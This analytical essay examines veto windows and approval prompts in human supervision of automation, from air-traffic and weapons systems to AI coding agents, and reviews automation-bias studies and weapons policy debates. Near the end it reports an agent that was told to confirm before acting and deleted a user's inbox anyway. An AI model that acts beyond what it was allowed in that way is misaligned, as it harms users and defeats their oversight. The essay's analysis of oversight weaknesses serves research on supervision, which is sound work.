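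In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio just as two busy streams of traffic were about to cross. It had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reports had also stopped, so nobody knew its height. Nobody could be sure where it would go either, because the rules suggested one course but the participants disagreed about what its pilots would do.

One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft at once and space them five miles apart. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might waste half the airspace. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have swamped the controllers with messages. Directing only the leading aircraft was more manageable, but controlled aircraft and those choosing their own paths could then have got in each other's way. Even a general warning was hard to word because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would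 do.

Eventually one of them asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another suggested that the other pilots would see the aircraft better on their collision-avoidance displays. But the aircraft had stopped reporting its altitude, so those displays were a weak safeguard.

Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early on, a controller does not know which aircraft will be affected, so an intervention has to cover many of them, which makes it hard to justify to the pilots and creates a lot of work. If the controller waits for better evidence, fewer aircraft need instructions, but each needs more detailed ones, and there may be too little time to give them.

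An alarm does not remove the problem, because someone has to decide when it should sound. Many of the conflicts flagged by an early alarm would have resolved themselves, while a late alarm makes the controller take over when the situation is already deteriorating. Dekker and Woods wanted the machine to show continuously how hard it was working, so that the person could start investigating before it reached its limit.

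They also doubted that controllers would learn from experience when to intervene. After a close call, controllers would probably start intervening earlier. But an early intervention leaves no evidence of whether it was needed, so controllers might gradually start waiting longer again, until the next close call.

This small exploratory study used still pictures of a radar screen and had no firm time limit, so the researchers did not measure how late was too late to intervene. They say that training could not remove the dilemma, but they did not test that. The participants could not agree on when or how to intervene, even with plenty of time to think.

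In another incident from the wider set of studies, the controllers found it easier to tell aircraft in general where not to go than to give each one a route. This suggests a partial solution, which is to give operators a limited way to intervene that causes little disruption, so that they can use it early without being certain. An operator whose only control is a switch that stops everything is much more tempted to wait for more evidence.

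### Four drones and one operator

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) compared management by exception with less automated designs. In the simulation, one person supervised four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. The researchers tested four levels of automated help, each at a slow and a fast pace of changes to the plan.

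Management by exception performed best on several measures, but it also led drones to destroy more friendly targets by mistake. A designer who looked only at the overall results might choose it without noticing these errors. Relying on overall results may be reasonable when an error wastes a little fuel, but not when it kills an allied crew.

Giving operators extra information about the future can take up the time it was supposed to save. The worst results came from a design meant to be collaborative, which predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to reduce the load. Operators tried to perfect the schedules of all four drones at once, when they only needed to sort out the next few minutes, and they became overwhelmed.

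Much of the drones' waiting time arose because the operator had lost track of what was going on. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that this limits how many vehicles one person can supervise, no matter how much of the work the drones do themselves. An operator with a veto over four drones has to understand each one's situation, and a veto window long enough for one drone may be too short when another needs attention at the same time.

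Ruff and colleagues reported in 2002 that management by consent had clear advantages over both management by exception and manual control when one person used several simulated vehicles to find targets. The experiment that found better average performance under management by exception used different tasks and software, so the two results need not conflict, but neither supports a general rule about which arrangement performs better.

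### Commission errors and the missile experiment

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a *commission error*, a person follows the machine's advice even though it is wrong. A right of approval or veto mainly guards against commission errors.

These errors can be very common in the laboratory. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes an experiment in which Skitka and colleagues asked people to watch simple gauges while doing a tracking task. The participants could check the computer's directions against other information, but 39 out of 40 made commission errors. Cummings takes this to mean that they almost always followed bad advice, but the figure doesn't quite show that, because someone who followed bad advice once would count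 the same as someone who always did.

Cummings also ran her own experiment, on a planned version of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles. If a new target appeared, an operator would have to choose quickly which missile to send, taking into account its fuel, its warhead and the importance of its original target.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain describe how 64 engineering students made this choice on paper. After about an hour and a half of training and a qualifying quiz, which six others failed, each student solved two problems while a fellow student timed them with a stopwatch. Both problems included a printed table of the missiles that could reach the new target. In one, the table also had symbols ranking the computer's three best choices.

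For half the students, the computer's first choice was wrong. They had intelligence information that its formula could not take into account and that made another missile the better choice.

The recommendations made the students significantly faster. Students were no slower when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that few of them stopped to work out the disagreement. They answered correctly less often when the recommendation was wrong (p = 0.024), but having recommendations made no significant difference to accuracy overall (p = 0.222).

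This evidence suggests automation bias but isn't strong. The students who got the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of information to consider, so their problem may have been harder. The clearest test would have been to give other students the same information without a recommendation. The researchers also used a statistical test designed for pairs of answers from the same people, although the right and wrong recommendations seem to have gone to different students.

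The experiment also can't support the use that Sharkey makes of it. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, he cites it as evidence against weapons for which the computer picks a target and a person approves it. The students chose missiles from a table, with or without a ranking, for a target that someone else had already selected, and they had nothing to approve. In Sharkey's classification, this is closer to a list of suggestions, which he thinks could be acceptable if people have time to deliberate.

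Cummings and Guerlain drew a more modest conclusion for the missile's control system. They let the computer work out which missiles could reach a target, because fixed rules determine that, but removed its recommendations until they understood the risk better.

### Looking without seeing

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises a better comparison, an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice building up in flight. Some had a computer that identified where the ice was, others had one that also recommended what to do, and others had no help. Pilots with a computer did better than those without when its information was correct and worse when it was incorrect, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that it was wrong. The harm was greater when the computer also recommended an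 action.

Manzey and colleagues then ran two experiments using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally runs by itself. When a fault occurs, an alarm comes on, a clock starts, and the participant has to find the cause and order the right repair while doing two smaller tasks.

Fifty-six engineering students took part in the first experiment, in four groups. The first group found the faults unaided. The second had a computer that diagnosed each fault. The third group's computer also listed the necessary actions. The fourth group's computer diagnosed each fault and carried out the necessary actions once the participant had confirmed the diagnosis, which is management by consent. The students practised for several hours, and the researchers warned them that the computer was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

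The computer was right 18 times in a row, and then it was wrong.

| Group | Wrong diagnosis of the final fault |
|---|---|
| No computer help | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, then automatic repair after confirmation | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Of the 42 students with help, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 58%, and the differences between the three kinds of help could easily be due to chance. The gap between the helped and unhelped groups is much less likely to be.

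The most surprising result is that 11 of the 18 students had already opened every reading they needed to discover the computer's error when they accepted its diagnosis, which the readings plainly contradicted.

Manzey and colleagues found that the students who caught the computer's error spent longer on each reading than they had when the computer was right. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed, and seem to have kept up the routine of checking after they had stopped paying attention to what the readings showed.

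This matters for any system that relies on approval or a veto. A designer can make the operator open certain screens before pressing a button and can record that they did, but such a record would have made it look as if those 11 students had supervised carefully.

### Whether the help was worth having

The same experiment also contains good evidence in favour of the computer. Students who had its help diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group over the same period. With the final fault included, the aided students were right about 98% of the time and the unaided group still about 91%, so the aided students made fewer mistakes overall despite the computer's error.

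If students accept 43% of the computer's wrong diagnoses and make no other mistakes, their error rate is 0.43 times the share of diagnoses that are wrong. By this rough calculation, their error rate would reach the unaided rate of 9% when the computer is wrong about 21% of the time, or about once in every five faults.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which makes the computer look better than it should. It also leaves out the likely effect of experience, since people who keep catching errors would probably become more careful, and this makes the computer look worse. Still, it explains why a system can produce automation bias and be useful at the same time. The bias becomes a strong argument against the system if its errors are frequent or much worse than the ones people make unaided.

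### How bias grows with a reliable machine

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested whether people check a machine less and less as it keeps being right. The participants were 88 engineering students, who used the version of the computer that made the repair after confirmation. Some students saw five correct diagnoses before the final error, and others saw 20. Half of each group had also seen the computer make a mistake at the beginning.

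| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier mistake | One earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed it (27%) | 0 of 22 followed it |
| 20 | 3 of 22 followed it (14%) | 2 of 22 followed it (9%) |

Trust changed roughly as expected. Among students who had not seen an early mistake, it rose over the first three half-hour blocks and then fell sharply after the final error. Students who had seen an early mistake needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their initial level of trust.

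Errors followed a different pattern. Among students who had seen no earlier mistake, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. The difference was not significant, so it does not show that long experience made them more careful. But the experiment also gives no evidence that commission errors steadily increase with each success.

The first experiment showed some signs of growing complacency. Over time, the students checked fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, though they still checked most of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues regard part of this decline as a sensible way to save effort, since the students had learned which readings they needed.

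Seeing the computer make one mistake had a larger effect. Only 4.5% of students who had seen it fail followed its final wrong diagnosis, compared with about 20% of those who had not. The students who had seen it fail also checked more of the essential readings (97.4% compared with 92.0%), and continued to do so after their trust had recovered.

The comparison rests on only 11 errors. Manzey and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold after a common correction for small samples. An earlier experiment in the same laboratory had a similar result, which makes the finding more credible. All of these students had been warned that machine errors were possible. If the finding is right, experiencing a convincing error does much more than such a warning, so trainers should let operators experience one.

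The researchers stopped the simulation after the final error and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the computer, six had skipped at least one essential reading. Another four had looked but could not correctly recall what they saw, and three of these remembered a normal value that would have fitted the computer's diagnosis. Only one had noticed the contradiction and accepted the advice anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

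So most of these students never properly took in the evidence, rather than weighing it and deciding that the computer knew better. Telling operators they have full authority to overrule a machine would probably not help with this, since people use that authority only when they notice a disagreement.

### What a countdown changes

Few of these designs included an actual countdown. Lorenz and colleagues used one in an experiment published in 2002, which involved an earlier version of the life-support task. According to Manzey and colleagues, one computer diagnosed faults and recommended actions, while another also carried out the actions unless the participant vetoed them within a fixed time.

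The participants with the veto spent more time checking the diagnoses, even though their system was more automated, possibly because they had nothing to gain by hurrying. Under consent, pressing the button sooner starts the repair sooner. In Manzey's first experiment, the group whose computer needed only a confirmation took about 21 seconds to order a correct repair, compared with 28 for the other two groups with computer help. With a fixed countdown, the repair starts at the same time however quickly the person finishes checking, so they may as well use the whole interval.

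A countdown might therefore encourage better checking than an approval button, if it leaves enough time to check. The evidence is thin. Manzey and colleagues point out that the groups in the Lorenz experiment were under different time pressure, and that practice strongly affected the results. Lorenz and colleagues also tested only one interval, so their experiment cannot show how short a countdown can be before it stops being useful. A proper test would give people the same fault and the same wrong diagnosis with, say, 10, 20 and 40 seconds to object.

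In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested whether people planning missile strikes would rely more on automation when short of time. Participants did use it significantly more often, but their overall strategy for solving the problem did not change significantly. They were apparently using the same approach and handing more of the steps to the computer.

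More automation can slow people down. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an Air Force simulation in which people planned routes for one or three drones. They took longer when automation was high, because they spent time verifying the computer's imperfect suggestions. A designer who assumes that operators need less time with more automation could make the veto window too short for operators who check the suggestions properly.

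A later experiment in the same series is relevant to systems that ask for consent to some actions and take others unless a human vetoes them. People assigned tasks to drones and then changed their routes. They worked faster when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A follow-up with a heavier workload also found better performance with similar levels, and signs that people in the mixed condition sometimes forgot what the automation was set to do. The Patriot officer who readied his launchers without realising that they would fire may have made the same kind of mistake.

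### Students, simulators and rare errors

Many of these experiments used students because they are cheap to recruit and available in large numbers. Students are acceptable substitutes for real operators for some purposes. Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students resemble the people who run automated plants, and their participants had hours of training on the task. The missile experiment is harder to generalise from because its students had trained for less than two hours.

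Expertise probably reduces some errors, but there is little reason to think it removes them. The pilots in the descent and icing experiments accepted actions they should have rejected, even though they were using skills they practised at work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

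Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem because a student who sends an imaginary missile to the wrong place suffers no consequences, while a real operator may have to defend the decision to an inquiry. Cummings cites a second experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people who had to justify their strategies and results in a computer flight simulation made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. Real accountability might have a similar effect, but it could also make operators reluctant to overrule a machine if they expect more blame for ignoring correct advice than for following bad advice.

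Laboratory experiments probably also understate automation bias in another way. People come to trust a real system over months or years, but an experiment lasts only a few hours. Machine errors are also far more common in the laboratory. Half the recommendations in the missile experiment were wrong, and in Manzey's first experiment the computer was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 coalition sorties. The misclassification rate was higher, since not every mistake led to a launch, but it was probably still much lower than in the experiments.

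If a machine misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 20,000 and a crew sees 1,000 friendly aircraft a year, the crew will wait an average of 20 years for its first error. Most operators who encounter an error will therefore be like the students who had never seen the computer fail. The relevant results for them are the 20% and 43% who followed the first wrong diagnosis, not the reassuring 4.5%.

Trainers could change that by inserting false classifications into exercises. But the benefit of seeing an early mistake has been shown only within a session of about two hours, and an operator might need it to last for years.

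## The dispute over veto windows in weapons policy

The evidence that operators make poor use of a few seconds has not settled what the rules for weapons should be. Some campaigners want to ban any weapon that attacks unless a person objects in time. Others reply that a ship under missile attack may not survive if its crew has to approve every shot. US policy instead rests largely on the idea that people should do most of their judging before a weapon is used, by limiting what it may attack, where and for how long.

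### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. He wrote his guidelines for the states that discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. He reduces the ten-level automation scale to five levels.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
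| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | The computer lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person has time to deliberate |
| 3 | The computer selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The computer selects a target and a person has a restricted time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The computer selects a target and attacks | Unacceptable |

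His first objection to level 4 is psychological. People can reason quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and time pressure easily disrupts the slow kind. When people reason quickly, they suppress doubt and ignore evidence that is not in view. In one of his examples, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter, but a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. An operator with five seconds and a picture of the man is unlikely to look for another explanation for the shooting.

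His other objection is legal. The law of armed conflict includes presumptions that protect civilians. For instance, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one. A veto window reverses the effect of doubt, because the attack goes ahead if the operator is still unsure when time runs out.

The legal objection is the stronger of the two because it applies however long the window is. Commanders could try to answer it by ordering operators to veto whenever they are unsure, but this works only if operators have time to look at every target, which brings back the psychological objection.

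Sharkey's evidence is weaker than his argument. He rejects level 3, in which a human must approve a target the software selects, because of Cummings's missile experiment, but that experiment did not test approval. He also blames short veto windows for the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, although it is not certain that the battery that hit the Tornado was in automatic mode.

### What air-defence operators are left to do

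*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) offers better support for Sharkey's position. It catalogues the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and looks closely at four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. Its cases are the Vincennes, Patriot, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (shot down over Ukraine in 2014) and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (shot down over Iran in 2020).

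Bode and Watts conclude that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator may have only one button to press, or none, but to do the job well, they have to know how the computer classifies tracks and where it tends to go wrong, understand what is happening in the surrounding airspace, and be able to question the computer's choice instead of trusting it. Bode and Watts want international law to require all of this, along with a means of aborting the attack. They regard stringent training as necessary but not enough to solve the problem.

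They also worry about precedent. At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems, and Bode and Watts think decades of routine use have made a few seconds of supervision seem normal. States may then be reluctant to accept a treaty that requires more.

The study examined systems selected because they had failed, so it shows how human control breaks down but not how often. More human involvement would not necessarily have prevented each failure, since on the Vincennes the crew itself made the mistake.

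### When waiting for approval costs the ship

The simplest argument against a universal approval rule is based on Montgomery's hypothetical case, in which supersonic missiles are less than five seconds from hitting a destroyer. Nobody could identify the missiles and approve a response in that time, so the rule would in practice prevent the ship from defending itself. Sharkey's legal presumption is also harder to apply here, because the targets are missiles and the people most obviously at risk are the crew.

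The number of missiles can be as much of a problem as their speed. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) describes crews switching the Phalanx gun to automatic when there are more threats than a person can track. He says the Navy has used Phalanx safely for decades, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea, but does not say how often it has fired at the wrong target.

Many governments have accepted this argument in practice. In *Army of None*, Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire on their own while a person supervises. A rule requiring human approval in every case would make all of them give up a capability they already rely on.

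### Setting limits in advance

The US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy first issued in 2012. Under the policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

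Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, says it deliberately omits the phrase "human in the loop." He reads the policy as requiring an informed human decision before the use of force.

Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile used where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the use of force, and an operator launches the missile, which then uses AI to find its target. Nobody can overrule it after launch. He argues that this involves as much human judgement as launching today's radar-guided missiles, and that the main difference is a smarter seeker.

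The directive makes up for the missing veto with requirements that apply earlier. Developers must test each weapon realistically, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them.

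Weapons that an operator supervises are exempt from this senior review when they protect crewed platforms or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". They may select only *materiel* targets, meaning equipment and not people. They must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those on testing and human judgement.

The U.S. Department of Defense has widened the exemption. It originally covered only defences on the platform or at the base they protected, and expressly barred them from selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version also covers networked defences located elsewhere and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Neither version sets a minimum time for the supervisor to intervene, so a veto window of either half a second or a minute could count as supervision.

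The weakness of judging in advance is that people have to foresee what might go wrong. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive's own list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also limits set in advance, and they were so broad that the Tornado met them.

The reviewers also need enough staff and information. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report on 10 Pentagon AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Officials on four of the projects said their requirements did not align with the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.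 The division that teaches these guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts.

The guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The report therefore doesn't show that the Pentagon is skipping the directive's reviews. But Horowitz's approach depends on careful work before and after deployment, and the report's findings cast doubt on whether the Pentagon is doing that work.

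### A missile salvo beside an air route

Suppose eight missiles are approaching a warship near a civil air route, and the ship's computer has wrongly classified an airliner as a ninth. The missiles will hit 45 seconds after the radar detects them. The ship's interceptors need 25 seconds to launch and reach them, and detection and display take another 8. The veto window is

45 − 25 − 8 = 12 seconds

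If the operator needs 4 seconds to check each track, they have time to check only three of the nine. In this example, the operator picks tracks at random and every check gives the right answer.

| Rule | Missiles the ship fires at, on average | Chance that it fires at the airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only at tracks the operator has checked and approved | 2.7 of 8 | 0% |
| Fire at every track unless the operator vetoes it | 8 of 8 | 67% |
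| Fire automatically away from the air route, and only with approval along it | Depends on where the missiles fly | 0% |

Someone in Montgomery's position would point to the first row, where the ship leaves more than five missiles unopposed. The crew could avoid this by approving all nine tracks at once, but then the approval would not protect the airliner.

In the second row, the operator has a working veto, yet the ship still fires at the airliner two times out of three. Sharkey could argue that calling this human supervision is misleading. But missile defence is the hardest case for his position. His guidelines make no exception for it and, taken literally, would require a person to deliberate before choosing each target, which would take even longer than approving the computer's choices.

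The third row shows the result of Horowitz's approach. The captain knows about the air route long before the attack and can restrict automatic fire near it. If two of the missiles fly along the route, the ship engages the other six automatically. Checking the remaining three tracks, the two missiles and the airliner, takes the operator exactly 12 seconds. The ship can fire at all eight missiles and spare the airliner. Setting the limit in advance works here because the operator has few enough tracks to check within the window.

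There is no time to spare, though, and an enemy who learned of the limit could send all eight missiles along the route. The crew would then face the situation in the first row again. The captain could instead restrict automatic fire by speed and height, since an airliner is much slower than these missiles and flies higher than those that skim the sea. The operator would then have to deal with slow attack drones.

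Sharkey has a good reply to limits based on place or timetable. He requires an operator to be able to respond to anything that has changed since the attack was planned, and civil aircraft can run late, as Flight 655 did, or change course. Horowitz could answer that ordinary guided missiles do not meet this standard either. The US government has opposed "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners use, partly for this reason. This objection shows that the standard would be disruptive, but it does not show that the standard is wrong.

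The disagreement is narrower for missile defence than for other weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, but only restrict the rest, so its proposal could allow automatic missile defence with suitable limits. Horowitz accepts that it is much harder to show that a weapon can judge whether an individual is a combatant than that it can recognise a ship or a plane. He also expects an autonomous tank to need a large degree of human oversight, because it would meet such varied targets and circumstances.

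### US policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. He gave the order in the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in national security. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, meaning people can monitor it and "take corrective action as needed", but does not specify how quickly they must be able to act. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

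The update was due on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December, which leaves the 2023 version as the latest public text.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to write parts of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft of the annual defence bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition. The draft adds that human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or terminate its action, and that the Pentagon would have to keep a record of failures and near misses.

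These provisions would bring US policy closer to requiring a veto. Depending on the wording, they might rule out the missile in Horowitz's example, which nobody can stop after launch. But a right to intervene could still be of little use if the law sets no standard for how much time the operator must have. The record of near misses might be more useful, because it could show how often operators intervene too late.

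Congress was still negotiating the final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If the provisions do not survive, they may return. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the committee largely based the provisions, is in line to chair the committee from January 2027.

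Some critics also want the directive's definitions revised. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that targeting software should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current rules, a weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, even if the person spent only a few seconds accepting a computer's suggestion.

This matters more as the number of targets grows. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* cites a Washington Post report that US forces used Anthropic's AI in finding and striking nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably worked in parallel, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on a target, but it suggests how much checking a requirement for human approval can involve.

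The Pentagon also wants to buy and use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for uncrewed and autonomous systems is due to begin operating by October 2027.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In early September, according to the Post, as relayed by Fakti.bg, US and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from the draft text. These included requirements that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike and that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way.

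The check on targets was a form of management by consent, which Sharkey considers inadequate even when compulsory. The requirement for predictability arguably mattered more to Horowitz's approach, because a commander cannot set sensible limits for a weapon without knowing how it will behave within them.

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, but without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

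About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. Brazil was one of seven countries that had proposed starting negotiations. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

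Supporters of a treaty could take it to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October, 163 states in an Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But a treaty negotiated there would bind only the states that joined it, and the countries that opposed binding rules in Geneva include some of the leading developers of these weapons.

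## AI agents that carry on unless a user interrupts

Office workers and programmers now face a milder version of the same choice between approving a machine's actions and vetoing them. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, using tools that let it act as well as write. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives running code and messaging other agents as examples of such actions. An agent asked to fix a bug might search the files, edit several of them, run tests and upload the result.

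Developers offer two basic designs. In one, the agent shows an approval prompt before each action and waits for an answer. In the other, the agent carries on while the user watches and can interrupt. This is management by exception, usually without a countdown. Many products let users switch between the two.

Users may think an agent will wait for their approval when it will actually carry on unless they interrupt it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She said she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Fortune, 2026). She had come to trust the agent after it worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

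Yue thought she had management by consent, in which the agent waits for approval before acting. She actually had management by exception, in which the agent acts unless someone stops it, and she could not reach the stop control. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites the case to show that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced limit. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) makes a similar distinction for coding agents, between checkpoints that the surrounding software enforces and checkpoints that exist only as instructions.

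### How quickly a user falls behind

Suppose an agent takes an action every 5 seconds, and a user needs 15 seconds to read and understand each one. The user reads them in order, starting with the first.

| Time since the first action | Actions taken | Actions read | Age of the action the user has just finished reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 3 | 1 | 15 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 9 | 3 | 35 seconds |
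| 10 minutes | 120 | 40 | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 45 minutes | 540 | 180 | 30 minutes |

The second and fourth rows match real working times. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes.

Approval prompts keep the user from falling behind the agent, but they slow the job down. If the agent waited 15 seconds for each of the 540 approvals, the 45-minute job would take three hours. Users would be strongly tempted to glance at each prompt for two seconds instead, which would cut the total to 63 minutes.

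Few people read everything an agent does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely they watch an agent depends on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have. One said that following an agent too closely turned a person from "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI". In the example, a user who reads every third action can keep pace with the agent, but never sees the other two-thirds and still finishes reading each action they read 15 seconds after it happened.

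### What users do with approval prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because users who rejected every bad action and approved the rest would have the same approval rate if 3% of the proposed actions were bad.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the test was about. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had answered 50 or more prompts.

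The testers were not risking their own code, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users. Low stakes alone would not explain why they did so much worse after many prompts, but paid testers may also get bored faster than people working on their own projects. Anthropic was also measuring its own product, and it published the result to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automated check.

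People did better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised 18 simulated actions, such as spending money and sending messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action, some relied on a model to review the actions, and others set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid each kind of action.

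Requiring approval for each action blocked 20 percentage points more of the excessive actions than the standing rules did, and the automated review blocked 14.5 points more. The rules did badly mainly because participants left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that got through under the rules, participants had explicitly approved 133.

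Approval did slightly better than automated review in Yan's experiment and far worse in Anthropic's. More than a third of the actions Yan's participants reviewed were excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. In real use, the proportion of actions that should be stopped is probably closer to that in Anthropic's experiment.

Users are much more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. Many of these rejections are probably disagreements about how to write the software rather than objections to something dangerous. Still, a plan requires only one decision, before any work starts, so users can take as long as they like over it.

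### From approving to interrupting

In Anthropic's study of autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% among those with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more critical, concluding that experienced users give agents more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

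The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of careful monitoring, because users could interrupt more even while supervising less overall. A user who approves each action can refuse at the prompt and rarely has to interrupt. Without prompts, interrupting is the only way to object. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic does not report how many interruptions came in time to do so.

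The data are also limited because they cover one company's customers, mostly doing software engineering, and because Claude itself classified the reasons for interrupting. The users who reached 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

### What makes the window long or short

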